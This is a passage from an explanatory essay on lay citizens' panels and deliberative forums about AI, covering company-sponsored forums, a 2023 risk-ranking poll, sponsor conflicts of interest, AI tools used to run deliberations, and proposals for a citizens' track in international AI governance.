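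All of these changes except the one about loneliness would suit a company that sells AI agents. The changes may also be reasonable, since people who learn what a tool can do often want to try it. Participants learned some facts but still had trouble with technical ones, such as why AI systems produce false statements. That is worrying for a panel on sentience, whose members would need to understand why a system might describe a feeling it doesn't have.

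### The questions no panel has taken up

| Deliberation | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Principles for chatbots' dealings with users |
| Meta forum, 2024 | About 900 in five countries | How AI agents should interact with users and personalise their help |
| Colorado AI act, 2025 | 202 nationally and 52 from Colorado | Rules for algorithms that make predictions and decisions |
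| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | Issues chosen by the members |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents, and where agents are most valuable |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 40 | How the county government should use AI |

As of early December 2026, no lay panel appears to have taken AI sentience, human extinction or a pause in AI development as its question. Panels have instead covered everyday uses, privacy and jobs, mainly because sponsors convene them on decisions the sponsors can make themselves. A county can adopt a policy and a company can change a default setting, but no institution is responsible for deciding whether chatbots deserve moral consideration. Landemore and Tang's proposed assembly would partly fill this gap by setting the pace of AI development.

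An early exercise shows how a sensible wish for practical results can remove the most radical answer. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asked 1,000 people to rank statements about how to make AI safe. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time, chose the one they preferred and could add their own. They received no briefing and didn't deliberate, except for six who later joined a discussion with OpenAI, so the exercise was an interactive poll rather than a mini-public.

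The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote the five most popular. The most popular was about making sure that people understand AI and don't rely too much on something they don't understand. Ten statements concerned advanced AI, including systems that take over or develop survival instincts, and this category ranked sixth of 15. Participants therefore considered catastrophe when presented with it, but ranked it below misuse and unreliable answers.

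However, the organisers removed statements they couldn't act on, giving the example of one that humanity shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. This made sense for an exercise meant to help companies test their models, but it meant that nobody could vote for stopping AI. A reader of the results might easily conclude that the public wanted better-regulated AI, even though people who wanted no AI had no statement to choose. A panel asked to judge acceptable risk must be able to answer that no risk is acceptable.

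OpenAI had promised to consider the results of this advisory exercise and respond. It agreed that developers needed to evaluate overreliance more thoroughly and listed related work it was already doing, but didn't commit to any particular change.

### Companies as sponsors

Meta's first forum was, as Democracy Technologies points out, the first deliberative poll that a private company had initiated to collect opinions relevant to its own products. Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, gives the company's reasons in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). She says that openness leads to better and safer products, and that Meta publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them.

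Stanford ran the process, the 2024 forum had a control group, and the results are public. These safeguards protect the measurement of participants' opinions more than the balance of the briefing. In 2023 an advisory committee chose the experts and the information briefs, which included arguments for and against each proposal. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that nobody named the committee's members or the experts they chose. Without the names, outsiders can't check whether any of them had worked for Meta or whether a prominent critic was missing.

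NBC News had also found that Meta's platforms had run hundreds of advertisements for a deepfake app. It might be reasonable to leave this out of a forum about chatbots, but participants judging how far to trust a company with AI would probably want to know, and a company is a poor judge of which of its own failings are relevant.

In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash took part in an industry-wide forum with Stanford. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says that the Collective Intelligence Project advised the companies. Involving several companies makes it harder for any one of them to slant the discussion towards its own product, but they all benefit if people use more AI agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users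 see the most value in them. The second question would suit market research. A consumer group would probably also have asked where people see the most danger.

Product forums can largely rely on public information, because participants only need to know what a feature does. A panel on catastrophic risk would need the results of developers' safety tests, so a company could influence it by deciding which results to release, even if it chose none of the speakers. An independent sponsor would have the same problem unless it could require companies to hand over their results.

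Companies are also involved in the debate about sentience. Google DeepMind published the paper in which Bales and Gabriel call for society to deliberate about AI consciousness. That doesn't make their argument wrong, and it is encouraging that people at an AI company want the public to have a say. But a company could have a financial interest in either answer, because it could lose a lot of money if the public decided that its systems deserved protection, and could gain from users' attachment to chatbots that seem conscious.

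### AI in the discussion room

Organisers increasingly use AI to run deliberations, as well as making it a topic of discussion. The small groups in Meta's forums met on a Stanford platform with automated moderation. Democracy Technologies notes that such platforms cost far less than in-person meetings and allow deliberation on a global scale, though some experts think people deliberate better face to face. Organisers could much more easily afford a panel of thousands, or several panels with different briefings, if they did not need a trained facilitator for every table.

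People seem wary of using AI in deliberation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, had 1,850 Germans each read descriptions of six tasks, with three randomly attributed to AI and three to humans. The tasks came from a set of 12 that included summarising arguments, checking facts and translating. Attributing a task to AI modestly reduced respondents' interest in taking part (by 0.15 standard deviations) and the quality of deliberation they expected (by 0.22). They particularly disliked AI summarising and organising arguments, which many researchers see as its most promising use, but they didn't mind it checking facts.

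For a panel on AI, who loses interest matters more than how much interest falls on average. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch estimate that the loss of interest was more than three times as large among people who worry much more than average about AI's risks as among those who worry much less than average. An AI-run panel on catastrophic risk could therefore lose many of the people most concerned about catastrophe before it first met.

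A similar bias could affect a panel on AI sentience. The loss of interest was small among people who readily attribute human qualities to AI, for instance by agreeing that it could develop consciousness or a sense of morals. An AI-run panel might therefore include too many such people. Organisers could correct for this by balancing the panel on attitudes to AI, if enough sceptics volunteered.

The respondents only read descriptions, and experience may change their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch mention an earlier experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with AI than with human facilitation. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they have that experience, so the recruitment problem remains even if those who attend end up satisfied.

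AI can also shape what members imagine. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* describes a citizens' jury in Brussels on a hypothetical AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. The organisers used speculative fiction and AI-generated pictures to help jurors discuss it. Pictures can make an abstract system easier to think about, but they would be risky in a deliberation on sentience. Jurors who saw a language model drawn with a sad face would probably be more sympathetic than jurors who saw a row of computers, though neither picture would be evidence about what the model feels.

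The greatest risk is in using chatbots to brief members. Conversations with chatbots can shift people's political opinions even when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. If a chatbot answered members' questions about AI sentience, its developer's training choices would affect the answers, and every member would get them from the same source. Organisers could offer systems from several developers, but those might share the same faults. Many human experts, by contrast, don't work for an AI company. The Swiss members avoided the problem by deliberating without AI, and said so in their preamble.

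Other writers see more promise in the technology. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, ask how AI could strengthen people's capacity to deliberate, which is a better aim than just making assemblies cheaper. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the best AI models could together produce a global constitution for AI that most people would accept, and notes that it is already possible to ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in one week. Such an exercise would reach far more people than any assembly, but most of them would answer without hearing the other side, and AI systems would help write the rules for AI. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions cannot yet govern AI-supported deliberation in ways that serve democracy.

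### A citizens' track in international governance

Several organisations want to make public deliberation a regular part of international decisions on AI. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for community assemblies and global deliberation. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, is its interim secretariat. The Track's listed supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly and many other non-profit groups and universities, but no large AI company.

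The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of its events in Geneva. At the end of that month it published recommendations for how the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, could support a citizens' track. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. These are still preparations, and no government has agreed to follow the assemblies' recommendations.

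Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) sets out several ways to organise global deliberation. Local partners could hold dialogues within a common framework and combine the findings in one report. Digital platforms could gather contributions from more people. An expert body could also commission existing assemblies to discuss AI, for example by paying a standing climate assembly to consider AI's environmental effects.

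Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, reports that about 65 Brussels residents would meet in autumn 2026 for the region's fourth climate assembly, this time on responsible and sustainable digital technology. Two specialists from FARI, a Brussels AI institute, would advise the participants and help analyse their proposals. Using an existing assembly saves the cost of starting one, but participants in a climate assembly have much more reason to discuss how much electricity AI uses than whether it can suffer.

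If community assemblies choose their own priorities, many will probably choose schools, jobs and public services, as the Swiss members did. Those are good subjects for a local assembly, but organisers of a citizens' track who also wanted advice on moral status or catastrophe would have to ask about them explicitly and provide speakers who could explain them. Local dialogues within a common framework would suit this well, because organisers could randomly assign two or three different briefings among the towns and see whether the answers differed.
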